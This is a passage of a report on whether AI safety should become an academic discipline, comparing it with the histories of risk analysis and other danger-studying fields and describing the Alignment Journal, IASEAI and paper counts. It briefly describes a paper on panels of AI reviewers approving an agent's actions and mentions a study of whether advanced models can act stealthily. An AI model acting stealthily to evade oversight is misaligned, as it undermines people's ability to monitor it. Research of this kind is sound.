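# Should AI safety become an academic discipline? What risk analysis, safety science and disaster studies show

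## What makes a field an academic discipline, and how can its effects be judged?

An academic discipline, such as physics, economics or history, is a field of study with its own university posts, degrees, journals and learned societies (membership bodies that run conferences and often own journals). Its members train their successors and judge one another's work. Sociologists call the process by which a loose group of researchers gains these lasting structures institutionalization. AI safety, meaning research on preventing harm from AI systems, is at an early stage of this process. It has a learned society, a peer-reviewed journal and a few courses. Risk analysis, safety science and disaster studies, three fields that study danger, began the process earlier and have reached different stages.

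The modern academic discipline is fairly young. Between 1870 and 1910, universities reorganized around 20 to 25 disciplines, each with its own department, as Klein describes in *Interdisciplining Humanities* (2021). Most of those departments stayed tiny for decades. *In Defense of Disciplines* (Jacobs, 2013), a sociologist's reply to critics of the department system, found that the typical American sociology department of 1936 had one professor and the largest had ten. Departments big enough for specialists to argue with each other came after the Second World War, around the time risk analysis, safety science and disaster studies began to organize.

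### Topics, centers and professions

A research topic is a question that people from several fields can pursue without leaving their own. In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram studied how many acquaintances it takes to link two strangers. City planners, historians and mathematical sociologists also worked on the problem, and Milgram hoped it would never belong to a single discipline.

An interdisciplinary center is a university unit that brings together people from several departments to work on a problem, usually with outside grants. Jacobs (2013) reported in *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities*, a talk to the US National Research Council, that the top 25 American research universities had an average of more than 100 centers each. Centers are easy to open and close. Duke University let most of its interdisciplinary initiatives lapse after five years, too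 short a time to recruit a doctoral student and see them graduate.

A profession differs from a discipline in that the law restricts who may practice it. The police can arrest someone for practicing medicine without a license, but anyone may practice sociology. Professional certification, which practitioners earn from a professional body rather than a university, is similar to a license but weaker. It matters in safety work because many of the people who use the research work in factories rather than universities.

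Some fields have journals and scholarly societies but lack the departments and degree programs of a full discipline. Demography, the study of populations, has respected journals, scholarly associations and international meetings. But when Jacobs looked, American universities had no stand-alone demography departments, offered no undergraduate degrees in it and ran only a handful of doctoral programs, so a young demographer had to find a job in sociology, economics or public health. Translational medicine, which turns laboratory findings into treatments, had new journals, societies and a $370 million research complex at the University of Pennsylvania. One of its societies already called it a discipline, but it had no departments or PhD programs.

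Scholars disagree about what counts as a discipline. For Jacobs, a discipline must have degree-granting departments at a large number of colleges. Even astronomy may not qualify by that standard, since only 119 American schools offered a bachelor's degree in it in 2009, against 1,039 for sociology. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, use "discipline" for any recognizably cohesive community of researchers, and so already count AI safety as one. Neither definition is much help in judging small technical fields. Jacobs's would exclude a subject with departments at fifteen universities, even though such a subject can train and judge its own members perfectly well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's would include a cohesive community with no posts of its own, which cannot be sure of having any members in thirty years.

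### The marks and what they give

Researchers who want to build a field usually start with meetings, because they are easy to organize. People find out who else works on the problem and what they call it. A journal comes next, giving researchers publications that promotion committees will recognize and reviewers who know the subject. A society gives the group officers, prizes and a contact for governments that want advice. Courses bring in students and lead teachers to agree on what a beginner should know.

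The later marks are expensive for a university. A chair is a professorship devoted to the subject that gives its holder a lasting salary and the standing to supervise others. Krishnan (2009), in *What Are Academic Disciplines?*, regards the creation of a chair at an established university as the usual way to found a discipline. A department adds more such posts and, more importantly, lets their holders choose new colleagues without having to persuade people from another field. Doctoral programs train candidates for these posts. Once a department hires mainly people with doctorates in its own subject, its members control the standards for entry and the field can train and hire its own successors.

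This order is only a tendency. Communications, the study of media and how people exchange messages, attracted undergraduates well before it had enough of its own PhDs to teach them. American bachelor's degrees in the subject rose from just over 10,000 in 1971 to nearly 77,000 in 2008. Its early teachers held degrees in other subjects, but by 2004 nearly 70 percent of communications faculty had a PhD in the field. Jacobs thinks accounts of new fields pay too little attention to undergraduates, and the experience of physics supports this. Despite its prestige, physics has lost its separate departments at many colleges because of low enrollments. A field that depends on grants and graduate seminars is even more vulnerable.

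Krishnan lists five intellectual criteria for a discipline (an object of study, a body of specialist knowledge, theories, a technical vocabulary and research methods) and adds a sixth, institutional form, as perhaps the most crucial. Not every discipline meets all six. English literature, for example, lacks an agreed method. Krishnan also observes that fields with "studies" in their name, a label disaster studies shares, usually have postwar origins and are somewhat short of theory or method.

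### Reputation, hiring and the charge of isolation

The sociologist Richard Whitley offers one explanation of why a field's organization might affect what its researchers find. Whitley (2000), in *The intellectual and social organization of the sciences*, treats each science as a "reputational work organization", in which people work to earn a good reputation among colleagues, which then brings jobs and funds. How strongly this constrains them depends on mutual dependence and task uncertainty. Mutual dependence is the degree to which researchers must use each other's results and persuade each other that their problems matter. Task uncertainty is the degree to which they disagree about which problems are worth solving and what a result means. When dependence is high and uncertainty is low, colleagues can hold a researcher to a common standard. When dependence is low and uncertainty is high,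 the field tends to split into loose schools, and a researcher whose work one school rejects can take it to another. Other sociologists of science have fairly complained that these two dimensions are hard to turn into survey measures, but they still explain why two fields with equally impressive journals might differ considerably in rigor.

In *Chaos of Disciplines* (2000), Andrew Abbott argues that the American list of disciplines has changed so little in a century largely because of how universities hire professors. The chapter "The Context of Disciplines" describes what Abbott calls dual institutionalization, in which the same disciplines organize both the national job market for professors and the internal layout of each university. A university that abolished its economics department would still have to hire from a market of economists, and its own graduates would have trouble finding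 jobs elsewhere. Kniffin and Hanks (2017), in *Antecedents and near-term consequences for interdisciplinary dissertators*, quote Abbott's conclusion that without radical change in hiring, the structure "will endlessly recreate itself". Abbott also argues that problems have life cycles, and that disciplines outlast them because they work on a larger scale than any single problem. This argument poses a difficulty for a field built around one kind of danger.

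Stephen Turner, another sociologist, is blunter and describes disciplines as cartels that keep jobs for their own graduates. Hiring records suggest that many jobs still go to outsiders. In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore traced 107,039 American tenure-track professors employed between 2011 and 2023 and sorted them into 116 fields. About 37 percent worked in a field other than that of their PhD. Even economics, which has a reputation for being closed, took 22 percent of its professors from outside, and international affairs took 96 percent. Smaller fields generally hired a larger share from outside than large ones did.

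Most of the people who crossed between fields kept the same subject, though. About 78 percent published on topics that matched one of the two fields both before and after the move, so it was mostly their department that changed. Those hired across a boundary waited on average 1.8 years longer for a tenure-track post. People whose doctoral work spans fields also have a harder time getting posts at top universities, according to *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines* (2025). So a field that studies danger can get professors without having its own departments, but its young researchers take a career risk that a sociologist of the family, say, does not face.

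The standard complaint against disciplines is that they turn inward. In 1969 the psychologist Donald Campbell drew each discipline as a tight cluster of specialties, with empty space between the clusters. He argued that ambitious scholars head for the center of their field, where the prestige is, and nobody studies the gaps. Jacobs replies that researchers move quickly into the gaps. Psychologists, sociologists, economists and political scientists all study schooling, and Jacobs found that ideas from psychology and sociology reached educational research with hardly any delay. The borders between disciplines are vague and nobody enforces them. Within each discipline, specialties compete for students, posts and journal space, which keeps any one group from becoming complacent.

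This is a good defense of sociology, but it is less clear how far it protects a small field, because it depends so heavily on breadth. The American Sociological Association has more than fifty specialist sections that compete with one another. A narrow field that wins its own departments gets the protected jobs without much of that internal competition. Jacobs's own evidence supports this concern, since interdisciplinary fields are often narrow and those that get departments increasingly hire their own graduates. The charge of isolation is therefore stronger against a future department of AI safety than against the departments Jacobs set out to defend.

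### Four fields that study danger

Risk analysis is the study of how to estimate, communicate and manage the chance and size of harm. Its best-known tool is quantitative risk assessment, which gives numerical estimates of how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be, such as harm from a chemical in drinking water or a nuclear reactor. The field has a journal and a society but few university departments.

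Safety science is the study of how accidents happen and how to prevent them, mainly in workplaces and technical systems such as refineries, railways and aircraft. It became more established in universities, with chairs, departments and degrees.

Disaster studies is mainly social science. Its researchers study how people and organizations prepare for, respond to and recover from events such as floods, earthquakes and explosions. The field grew out of civil defense contracts and now has its own degrees.

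AI safety covers a wide range of work, from testing how models behave under attack to theoretical arguments about systems that do not exist yet. Alignment research is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should cover all harms from AI, including bias and loss of privacy, while many of its members use the name only for work on catastrophes. The choice of boundary affects whose work researchers read, who sets the priorities and whom governments treat as experts.

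### Rigor, independence and influence

Academic status is worth having if it improves the work or its uses. For a field that studies danger, three things matter most.

Rigor is how well a field's methods are tested, how closely independent users of a method agree, and whether researchers drop methods that fail. Academic departments may improve rigor because, as Turner argues, people with the same training can judge each other's work, and outsiders can judge the training. Turner also worries that disciplines fossilize. Shared training can teach everyone in a field to make the same error. The best evidence of rigor therefore comes from direct trials, in which two teams apply the same method to the same industrial plant and someone compares their answers. Where accidents are common enough to count, researchers can also compare predicted rates with actual ones. Other useful evidence is whether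 researchers have abandoned a method because it failed, and who exposed the failure. Growth in the number of papers is very weak evidence, because reviewers who use an untested method themselves will accept papers that rely on it.

Independence is researchers' freedom to choose questions and publish results that their funders or subjects dislike. Summers, in a dissertation on how scientists earn their rewards, separates the employer from the discipline. Scientists follow the employer's directions in exchange for what it can offer, and they share findings with colleagues elsewhere for different rewards. Their standing among those colleagues lets them risk displeasing the employer. Jacobs adds that sheltered hiring allows people to spend years on work with no immediate use, and Brint (2012), in *The Market Model and Growth and Decline of Academic Fields*, writes that the basic disciplines have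 some autonomy from both the market and the state.

But professors also need grants. The sociologist Raymond Mack remarked in 1969, with some embarrassment, that social science research tends to go where the money is. Useful evidence of how much funders influence a field includes contracts that let a funder review results before publication, the share of the field's income that comes from a single source, and above all cases in which someone published an unwelcome result and kept their job. A lack of open disputes is hard to interpret, because it may mean either that funders leave researchers alone or that researchers have learned which questions to avoid.

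Influence is the effect of a field's findings on decisions by governments, companies and the public. Universities can give a field authority, but authority does not always produce results. Jacobs points out that American schools of education have a century of research behind them, yet the country's educational gaps remain. Good evidence of influence is a decision that a finding changed, such as a rewritten rule, a redesigned plant or a revised evacuation plan, with documents or testimony connecting the two. Committee seats are weaker evidence, and so are citations in official reports, because officials often cite research to support decisions they have already made.

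The tests can also conflict. When a regulator writes a method into law, its inventors gain a great deal of influence, but the method becomes much harder to drop.

### What three histories can show

Suppose a reactor accident frightens a country. Parliament funds accident research, a university uses some of the money to open a department, and parliament also tightens the rules for reactors. Ten years later, the department's professors sit on the advisory boards and the reactors are safer. The department may have helped, but it is also possible that the reactors are safer only because of the public's fear, which would have led parliament to pass the same rules without the department.

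Measuring how becoming a discipline changed risk analysis would require comparing it with a field that met the same accidents and got the same money but never founded a society or a journal. No such field exists. Questions like this are hard to answer even with plenty of data. Kniffin and Hanks found that Americans who wrote interdisciplinary dissertations earned about 2 percent less in the year after graduation. The gap came from who took postdoctoral posts, the temporary research jobs that often follow a PhD, rather than from a direct penalty for working across disciplines. They could work this out because they had survey answers from tens of thousands of new doctorates, whereas there are far too few fields that study danger to allow a similar analysis.

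The choice of cases probably also makes institutionalization look more successful than it is. This report examines risk analysis, safety science and disaster studies because they resemble AI safety, but also because they survived. Fields that dissolved early leave historians few records.

Comparisons can still provide some evidence. Comparing a field before and after it gained a journal or a department at least shows the order of events. If its methods improved ten years before the first department opened, the department did not cause the improvement. An improvement that came afterward may still have had other causes, since better computers and accident records would have helped anyway, so it makes sense to check whether a neighboring field without departments improved over the same years.

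Comparisons between fields are confounded by other differences. Safety science has more departments than risk analysis, but it also studies workplace injuries, which happen every day, whereas reactor meltdowns are extremely rare. Safety researchers can therefore check their predictions more easily, however their universities are organized. Comparisons within one field avoid part of this problem. University and contract researchers who studied the same hazards in the same decade differ mainly in who employed them, although the more independent-minded may have chosen to work at universities.

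A single case is better evidence against a general rule than for one. If one well-established department taught a failed method for decades, then departments do not guarantee rigor. If one group changed a national policy without having a department, then influence does not require one. Letters, contracts and minutes can sometimes also show how an effect came about, as when a professor refuses to soften a report and the university supports the refusal. Three cases cannot show how often such things happen.

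## How far has AI safety gone toward becoming a discipline?

AI safety began as a subject for essays. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and so would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) traces how the subject grew out of such arguments, which had no data or formal framework behind them. Universities took up the subject late. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer with no academic post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that at first meant to build a safe advanced AI. It later turned to studying the dangers and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened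 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, but online communities still hosted much of the debate.

Two things changed this in the 2010s. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought publicity and probably money, and deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, gave researchers real systems to experiment on. New institutes opened, and the companies building AI started their own safety research. Burden and colleagues conclude that a "formalised academic discipline" had formed, though they also write that only hundreds of people were working on the most serious risks. Their evidence is mainly about how the field's ideas developed, with decision theory replacing speculation and researchers later adding experiments. A field can become more rigorous without gaining professorships, so their history doesn't show how far AI safety has come as an institution.

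### A journal for alignment research

A researcher with a new theorem about alignment has had few good places to publish it. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that opened in 2026, reviewed the options in an early plan. Traditional journals are slow, and their reviewers often don't know the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences are faster, but the founders think they reward short-term performance gains over understanding. Workshop papers do little for a researcher's career. Ideas spread quickly on the Alignment Forum, a website where many alignment researchers post their work, but only the most popular posts get close scrutiny from experts.

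Conferences carry most of the prestige in machine learning, so starting a journal was an unusual choice. The founders wanted to publish all year instead of waiting for an annual deadline, and they suspected that deadlines make reviewers sloppy. They also wanted to avoid the work of running an event. Conferences draw many of their reviewers from the people submitting papers, and the founders hoped to bring in reviewers from neighboring disciplines.

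Authors may not publish the same work both in the journal and at a conference, although the editors will consider a much expanded version of a conference paper. A doctoral student with a strong result may therefore have to pass up a conference that any computer science hiring committee would recognize, in favor of a journal that has no reputation yet.

The journal also pays its reviewers, which few journals do. The founders proposed a base payment of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. Their formula adds $100 for each week the review beats a four-week deadline, and $300 if the reviewer writes a public summary of the paper. For a 20-page paper, the base is $500, and an excellent review that arrives two weeks early earns $1,500 if the reviewer also writes the summary. The founders think about $3,000 a paper is reasonable, given their estimate that a typical American research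 paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

The founders had tried something similar with the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, offering $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer the authors afterward. The conference also had deadlines, so it is hard to tell how much the money helped. The founders acknowledge that an editor could overpay a friend, and that other academics might see the scheme as one more way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some good reviewers can't take the money, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They can ask the journal to give it to charity, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive.

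The public summary, or "reviewer abstract", is probably the more useful experiment. Most journals reduce weeks of expert reading to a yes or a no. Here, one reviewer writes a few paragraphs on what an accepted paper contributes, where it is weak and who should read it, so readers can see which doubts remained. The authors need not agree with the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they find it unacceptable. Reviewers' names become public by default once the journal accepts a paper, which puts a careless reviewer's reputation at risk. Rejected papers get no summary and their reviewers stay anonymous, including any who unfairly reject a good paper.

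The Alignment Journal has a narrow scope. Under its statement of scope, a submission must make a claim whose importance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The editors reject without review any paper that only presents a new benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for scoring AI models. They treat papers that test what a model can do, or tends to do, the same way unless those papers also offer a theoretical or conceptual advance. They welcome experiments that test a more general claim. They also want more negative results, such as impossibility theorems and refutations of published work, though the organizers did not initially plan to publish replications of experiments.

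The new AI safety journal's rule makes sense when models go out of date within months, but it excludes much of the daily work of AI safety researchers. Burden and colleagues count benchmarks among the signs that the field was maturing, because benchmarks let researchers measure whether a safety method works. The journal's founders worry that researchers will chase scores without understanding anything. Both views have merit, but the rule makes it easier for theorists to gain recognition from the journal than for researchers who run tests.

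Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions, and seven advisers offer guidance without handling papers. The editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment group at MIT, and Vanessa Kosoy, who works outside academia on mathematical guarantees for safe agents. The advisers include Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI models on human feedback. Philanthropic funds, chiefly the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, pay for the first year.

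The editors of *The Alignment Journal* first invited selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on October 22 that submissions were open, as planned. That day, the journal's home page listed four papers under review, none published, and three of nine reviewer places filled.

One of the four papers gives a good idea of what the editors want. It is about an AI agent that takes too many actions for a person to approve each one. The person could delegate approval to a panel of AI reviewers, but those reviewers may have different goals. Suppose each reviewer approves an action only if it serves that reviewer's goals at least as well as a safe default. The paper proves that requiring unanimous approval protects the person exactly when the person's interests equal a weighted sum of the reviewers' interests,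 with no negative weights, plus a term that no possible action can push below zero. If no reviewer is worse off than under the default, every part of the sum is zero or more, so the person isn't worse off either. No single reviewer has to share the person's values. The result doesn't depend on any particular AI model, so it should still hold when today's models are obsolete.

### A learned society

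The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the closest thing AI safety has to a learned society. According to Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, it was founded in 2024, is based in Paris and has the computer scientist Stuart Russell as its president. It held its first conference in February 2025 at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, gave a keynote remotely, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* reported. The meeting ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and industry, according to *IASEAI '25* (2025) by CAIP, an American policy group.

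The second conference took place in Paris from February 24 to 26, 2026. DFKI's *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*, a report from a German AI research center, mentions participants from universities, politics, civil society and industry. The center's researchers presented a design that separates an AI agent's moral rules from its practical decisions. They also helped run a workshop on what counts as effective human oversight.

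Papers from the meeting appeared in July 2026 in the Proceedings of IASEAI Conference, which has 58 items. One proposes an international agreement against building superintelligence too early, and another tests whether advanced models can act stealthily. A third reviews 775 data centers outside the United States. A fourth presents a statistical model that predicts foot complications in diabetic patients in Ontario after they leave the hospital. Few people could referee all of these, and their authors have little need for one another's results, so mutual dependence, in Whitley's terms, is low.

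IASEAI is also partly a campaigning body. Its mission includes shaping policy, and it takes other organizations as affiliates, including CDAC Network, whose executive director sits on IASEAI's council. Much of its money comes from philanthropy. *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), a grant notice from the Future of Life Institute, lists $1.85 million in general support, and a second notice from the institute (2026) lists another $1.95 million. Many older societies also lobby governments, but most had a settled body of researchers first.

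### Courses, centers and posts

Teaching is less developed than publishing. An AI evaluation program in Valencia, Spain, describes itself as a step toward a formal discipline. It teaches students to test AI models, but the Alignment Journal tends to reject such work when it comes without theory. The field's first courses and its first journal may therefore give beginners different ideas of good research. King's College London and Imperial College London began a joint doctoral training center in "safe and trusted" AI in 2019. Many newcomers learn the subject outside degree programs, through fellowships such as the one run by Principles of Intelligence, the nonprofit that hosts the Alignment Journal.

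Research centers are easier to find. MIT has its Algorithmic Alignment Group, and Carnegie Mellon has a lab that studies how AI systems can cooperate. Such groups usually belong to a computer science department or another established unit, which decides who gets a permanent job. The Future of Humanity Institute had done as much as any university group to start the field. It had influential ideas and large donations, but it belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and had no power to appoint staff itself. By the institute's own account, the faculty froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. The institute closed in April 2024.

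The professors on the Alignment Journal's two boards hold posts in subjects such as computer science, electrical engineering, theoretical neuroscience and mathematics. Their careers show how easily alignment researchers move between employers. Benjamin Van Roy is a professor at Stanford and also leads a team at Google DeepMind. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is a mathematics professor at Toronto and also works on OpenAI's safety team. Daniel Murfet left the equivalent of a tenured post in mathematics at Melbourne to head research at Timaeus, an independent group. A young researcher might reasonably conclude that a university post is useful but that a chair in alignment is unnecessary.

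### How many people work on it

Estimates of the field's size vary widely with how the field is defined. The best recent count of papers comes from Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, mostly on machine learning and language processing, held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of AI ethics, the study of harms such as biased or unaccountable algorithms. A language model checked the matches, leaving 6,442 papers.

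The yearly number of papers rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, according to the version Roytburg and Miller published in the IASEAI proceedings. (The figure for 2025 is lower, but it lacks two of the largest conferences.) Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 used only safety keywords, which is less than 3 percent of everything the conferences published. Of the 9,634 people who wrote on safety and never on ethics, only 1,233 appeared on two or more of the papers. The rest may have worked on safety only briefly, or helped a colleague with one project.

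These figures put the field at hundreds of people, more than a thousand, or nearly ten thousand, depending on who is included. Burden and colleagues' "hundreds" refers to people working to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction, while Roytburg and Miller's keywords cover a much wider group. The 1,233 repeat authors are perhaps the most relevant figure for a discipline, since a journal needs people who will still be around to review next year's papers. But that figure leaves out people who wrote on both safety and ethics, and anyone who publishes only in company reports or on forums.

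None of these counts separates universities from companies and nonprofits, because Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by vocabulary, not employer. So many people hold two jobs that a clear division might not mean much anyway.

### What counts as AI safety

The numbers are harder to interpret because researchers disagree about what they are counting. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe three definitions of the field in current use. The Safety Conception, the broad definition they favor, covers all work on preventing harm from AI. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field mainly to disasters that future systems might cause. The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, which finds and reduces hazards in designed systems, and includes only work that uses safety engineering's methods.

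Many AI safety researchers would accept the Safety Conception if asked, but they often act as if it were false. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find the same inconsistency in Wikipedia's article on AI safety, which starts with harmful consequences in general and then says that the field is particularly concerned with threats to humanity's existence.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge the definitions by two tests. A good definition should explain what typical AI safety projects have in common, and using it should help to reduce harm. The Engineering Conception does badly on the first test because it excludes Bostrom's theoretical arguments, which helped to found the field, and proposals to license the largest AI models. The Catastrophic Conception does badly on the second because, if governments take "AI safety experts" to mean people who study future disasters, they may never hear from those who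 study the harms that AI is doing now.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Safety Conception leaves out a good deal of AI ethics, in reply to the worry that it covers all of it. It excludes work that is not mainly about preventing harm. For example, some philosophers ask who may legitimately hold power over AI, or what justice requires for the people it has harmed, and others look for ways AI could improve political life.

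This is a good answer to the charge that the definition is empty. But a definition used to found a discipline should also pass a third test, which is whether the discipline's members can judge one another's work. A specialist in decision theory can check the proof about panels of AI reviewers but is not qualified to referee a medical model of foot complications. The narrower definitions do better on this test. The new institutions have in effect chosen different definitions. IASEAI's is close to the Safety Conception. The Alignment Journal's stated aim is to help design a superintelligent AI that shares human values, and it is unlikely for now to review papers on ethics, governance or the effects of AI on society.

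### Safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers have become. They labeled each author as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in that person's papers, then mapped who had written with whom. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, they report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one group. A chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random on the same network.

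That is good evidence of a divide, though a less dramatic one than their talk of a "schism" suggests, because 51 percent of the repeat authors were mixed. However, a single paper with one keyword from the other side was enough for an author to count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on very few people. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure is still 52.9 percent when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. Most of this concentration therefore comes from the structure of the whole network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, rather than from the divide between safety and ethics.

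Some ethics researchers argue that the attention paid to hypothetical catastrophes draws money and talent away from people whom AI already harms. Some on the engineering side complain that a demand for "justice" doesn't tell anyone what to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller think safety and ethics researchers need each other, and they recommend shared benchmarks, joint conference sessions and mixed panels of reviewers. They praise IASEAI for bringing both groups to one meeting but point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

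Like many young fields, AI safety has first acquired the features of a discipline that are easiest to set up. It still mostly lacks those that would give its researchers permanent jobs in the field.

| Mark | State in late 2026 | What there is |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings | Present | IASEAI's conferences in Paris, with published proceedings, and workshops at machine learning conferences |
| Learned society | Partial | IASEAI, which also campaigns on policy |
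| Journal | Partial | The Alignment Journal, open to all since October 2026 but mainly for theoretical work, with nothing published as of October 22 |
| Research centers | Present | Groups inside established departments; Oxford's closed in 2024 |
| Courses | Partial | Scattered offerings, such as the evaluation program in Valencia, and fellowships that grant no degree |
| Doctoral programs | Partial | A joint training center in London; elsewhere, students usually take doctorates in other subjects |
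| Chairs | Partial | Professors who lead alignment groups but hold posts in other subjects |
| Departments | Absent | No established department that hires and promotes people for work in AI safety |
| Agreed subject matter | Absent | Rival definitions, and a measurable gap between safety and ethics researchers |

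## Why did risk analysis gain a journal and a society but few departments?

More than forty years ago, risk analysis was roughly where AI safety is now. Its researchers founded a society in 1980 and a journal in 1981, and both did well. Few departments or degrees followed, although several of the Society's presidents wanted them. The most detailed account of those years is Paul Deisler and Richard Schwing's *History of the Society for Risk Analysis Through the Year 2000*. Both were insiders. Deisler, a retired Shell executive, had been the Society's president, and Schwing had helped organize one of the field's early conferences, at General Motors. They are proud of the Society but fairly open about what it failed to do.

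### Nowhere to publish

In the 1970s the US Congress passed a series of environmental laws, and new agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to enforce them. Much of the work was about cancer. The National Cancer Institute was testing chemicals on animals, usually at doses up to the most the animals could tolerate, and many of the chemicals caused tumors. Newspapers reported such findings so often that people joked about the "carcinogen of the week". The Ames test, a quick laboratory check for substances that cause mutations, was so easy to run that high school students tried it on food and household products. The press then called many of those products carcinogens, although the test cannot show that a substance causes cancer.

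Regulators had questions that no single science could answer. If a solvent gives rats tumors at a thousand times the dose a factory worker breathes in, judging the danger to the worker requires knowing how rats differ from people and how much solvent is in the factory air. It also requires choosing a curve to extend the results from the high experimental doses to the low factory ones, and that choice can change the answer enormously. Each federal agency had its own way of doing this. In 1977 five of them formed a group to agree on a common policy, which caused much controversy. By the end of the decade, agencies, national laboratories, companies, consultancies and universities all employed people to do this kind of work.

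Risk analysts had trouble publishing their work. Editors of journals on cancer and mutation wanted papers that stayed within those subjects, and papers on risk almost never did. Some analysts published in journals with a slight interest in risk, where other analysts were unlikely to see their papers. Others wrote reports that many libraries didn't hold. According to Deisler and Schwing, analysts were doing good work but could not easily follow one another's results, and many felt cut off from the disciplines they had trained in.

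In January 1979 Robert Cumming, a biologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, set off on a five-week lecture tour of European laboratories. He ended the tour in Stockholm, where he spent five days with Lars Ehrenberg, a geneticist who, like him, worked on mutation. In February the two planned an international journal for every discipline relevant to risk, but they were not thinking of founding a society. They expected that specialists would struggle to understand each other's papers, and they wanted editors on both sides of the Atlantic.

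Each then asked colleagues whether they would want such a journal. Cumming spoke to 40 to 50 American scientists and to four federal agencies, and Ehrenberg reported a similar number of conversations in Europe. Almost everyone was in favor. That summer Morton Mendelsohn, a research director at a California laboratory, advised Cumming to stop talking and start acting.

### A society to own the journal

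Eleven people met at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington on October 1, 1979. They took it for granted that there would be a journal and spent much of their time discussing whether it should belong to the publisher, a new nonprofit company, or a new scientific society. Several worried that researchers would lose control of the journal if the publisher owned it. Gary Flamm, a government scientist, suggested a society, and most of the others agreed.

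The organizers began with a marked-up copy of the Society of Toxicology's constitution. They incorporated the Society for Risk Analysis on August 28, 1980, and signed a contract with Plenum, a commercial publisher, that left editorial policy and copyright with the Society. The Society had about 300 members when the first issue of *Risk Analysis* came out in March 1981, and 443 by June.

The journal grew quickly, from 1,000 members and 500 libraries in 1985 to 1,400 members and 733 libraries by 1989. In 2000 its impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers, was the second highest among the 29 journals in its category, mathematical methods in social science. That was an odd category for a journal conceived by two mutation researchers, and a sign that the field fitted the existing categories badly.

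Most of the founding group worked for government agencies in or near Washington, not for universities. The journal's success over its first twenty years did not noticeably shift its editorial board toward universities. The first board, in 1981, had 54 members: 29 from universities or research institutes, 24 from government or its laboratories, and one from the private sector. By 2000 the board had 84 members. Universities and research institutes supplied 44 of them, still slightly over half, while the number from government had fallen to 15 and the number from the private sector had risen to 25.

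This probably explains part of why risk analysis gained a journal and a society but few departments. A toxicologist at the EPA in 1980 already had a salary and a doctorate, but lacked a place to publish and people to talk to. The Society supplied both. Departments would mainly have helped the next generation, who were not at the meetings.

### Thirteen meanings of "risk"

The Society also had trouble defining its subject. After an early attempt to agree on definitions failed, it appointed a Definitions Committee in 1985, under the risk consultant Lawrence Gratt, to produce a set of terms that everyone in the Society could accept. The committee grew from 8 experts to 14, and at one point it was considering 13 definitions of "risk".

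Analysts disagreed about what risk is, as well as about words. In the first issue of the journal, Stan Kaplan and John Garrick reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? On this view, a description of risk is a list of scenarios, each with its own probability and consequence. Other analysts measure risk by the expected loss, multiplying each probability by its consequence and adding up the results.

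Suppose one factory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills one person, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000. Measured by expected loss, they are equally risky, at 0.001 deaths a year. They differ on Kaplan and Garrick's list, which records probability and consequences separately. An analyst who also counts weak evidence as part of the risk might be more worried about the second factory, because nobody has ever seen the accident. Analysts using these three definitions could agree on every fact about the factories and still give a regulator different advice.

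By mid-1986 the committee had decided that it could not define "risk analysis" in a way that suited all its members. By March 1987 it had also given up on defining "hazard", "risk", "risk assessment" and "risk characterization", and felt it was back where it had started. It then took on the easier job of helping people understand how usage differed between specialties. The committee met again at the Society's 1988 conference, but Deisler and Schwing could find no record of the outcome or of anything it did afterward.

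In 1985 Michael Gough, the Society's incoming treasurer, wrote that few members would answer "I'm a risk assessor" if someone asked what they did. They would say they were biologists, engineers or lawyers. Gough found it hard to imagine the same people together in any other organization. This mix of professions made for lively conferences, but a university needs to know whom to hire before it can open a department.

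### The argument over a doctorate

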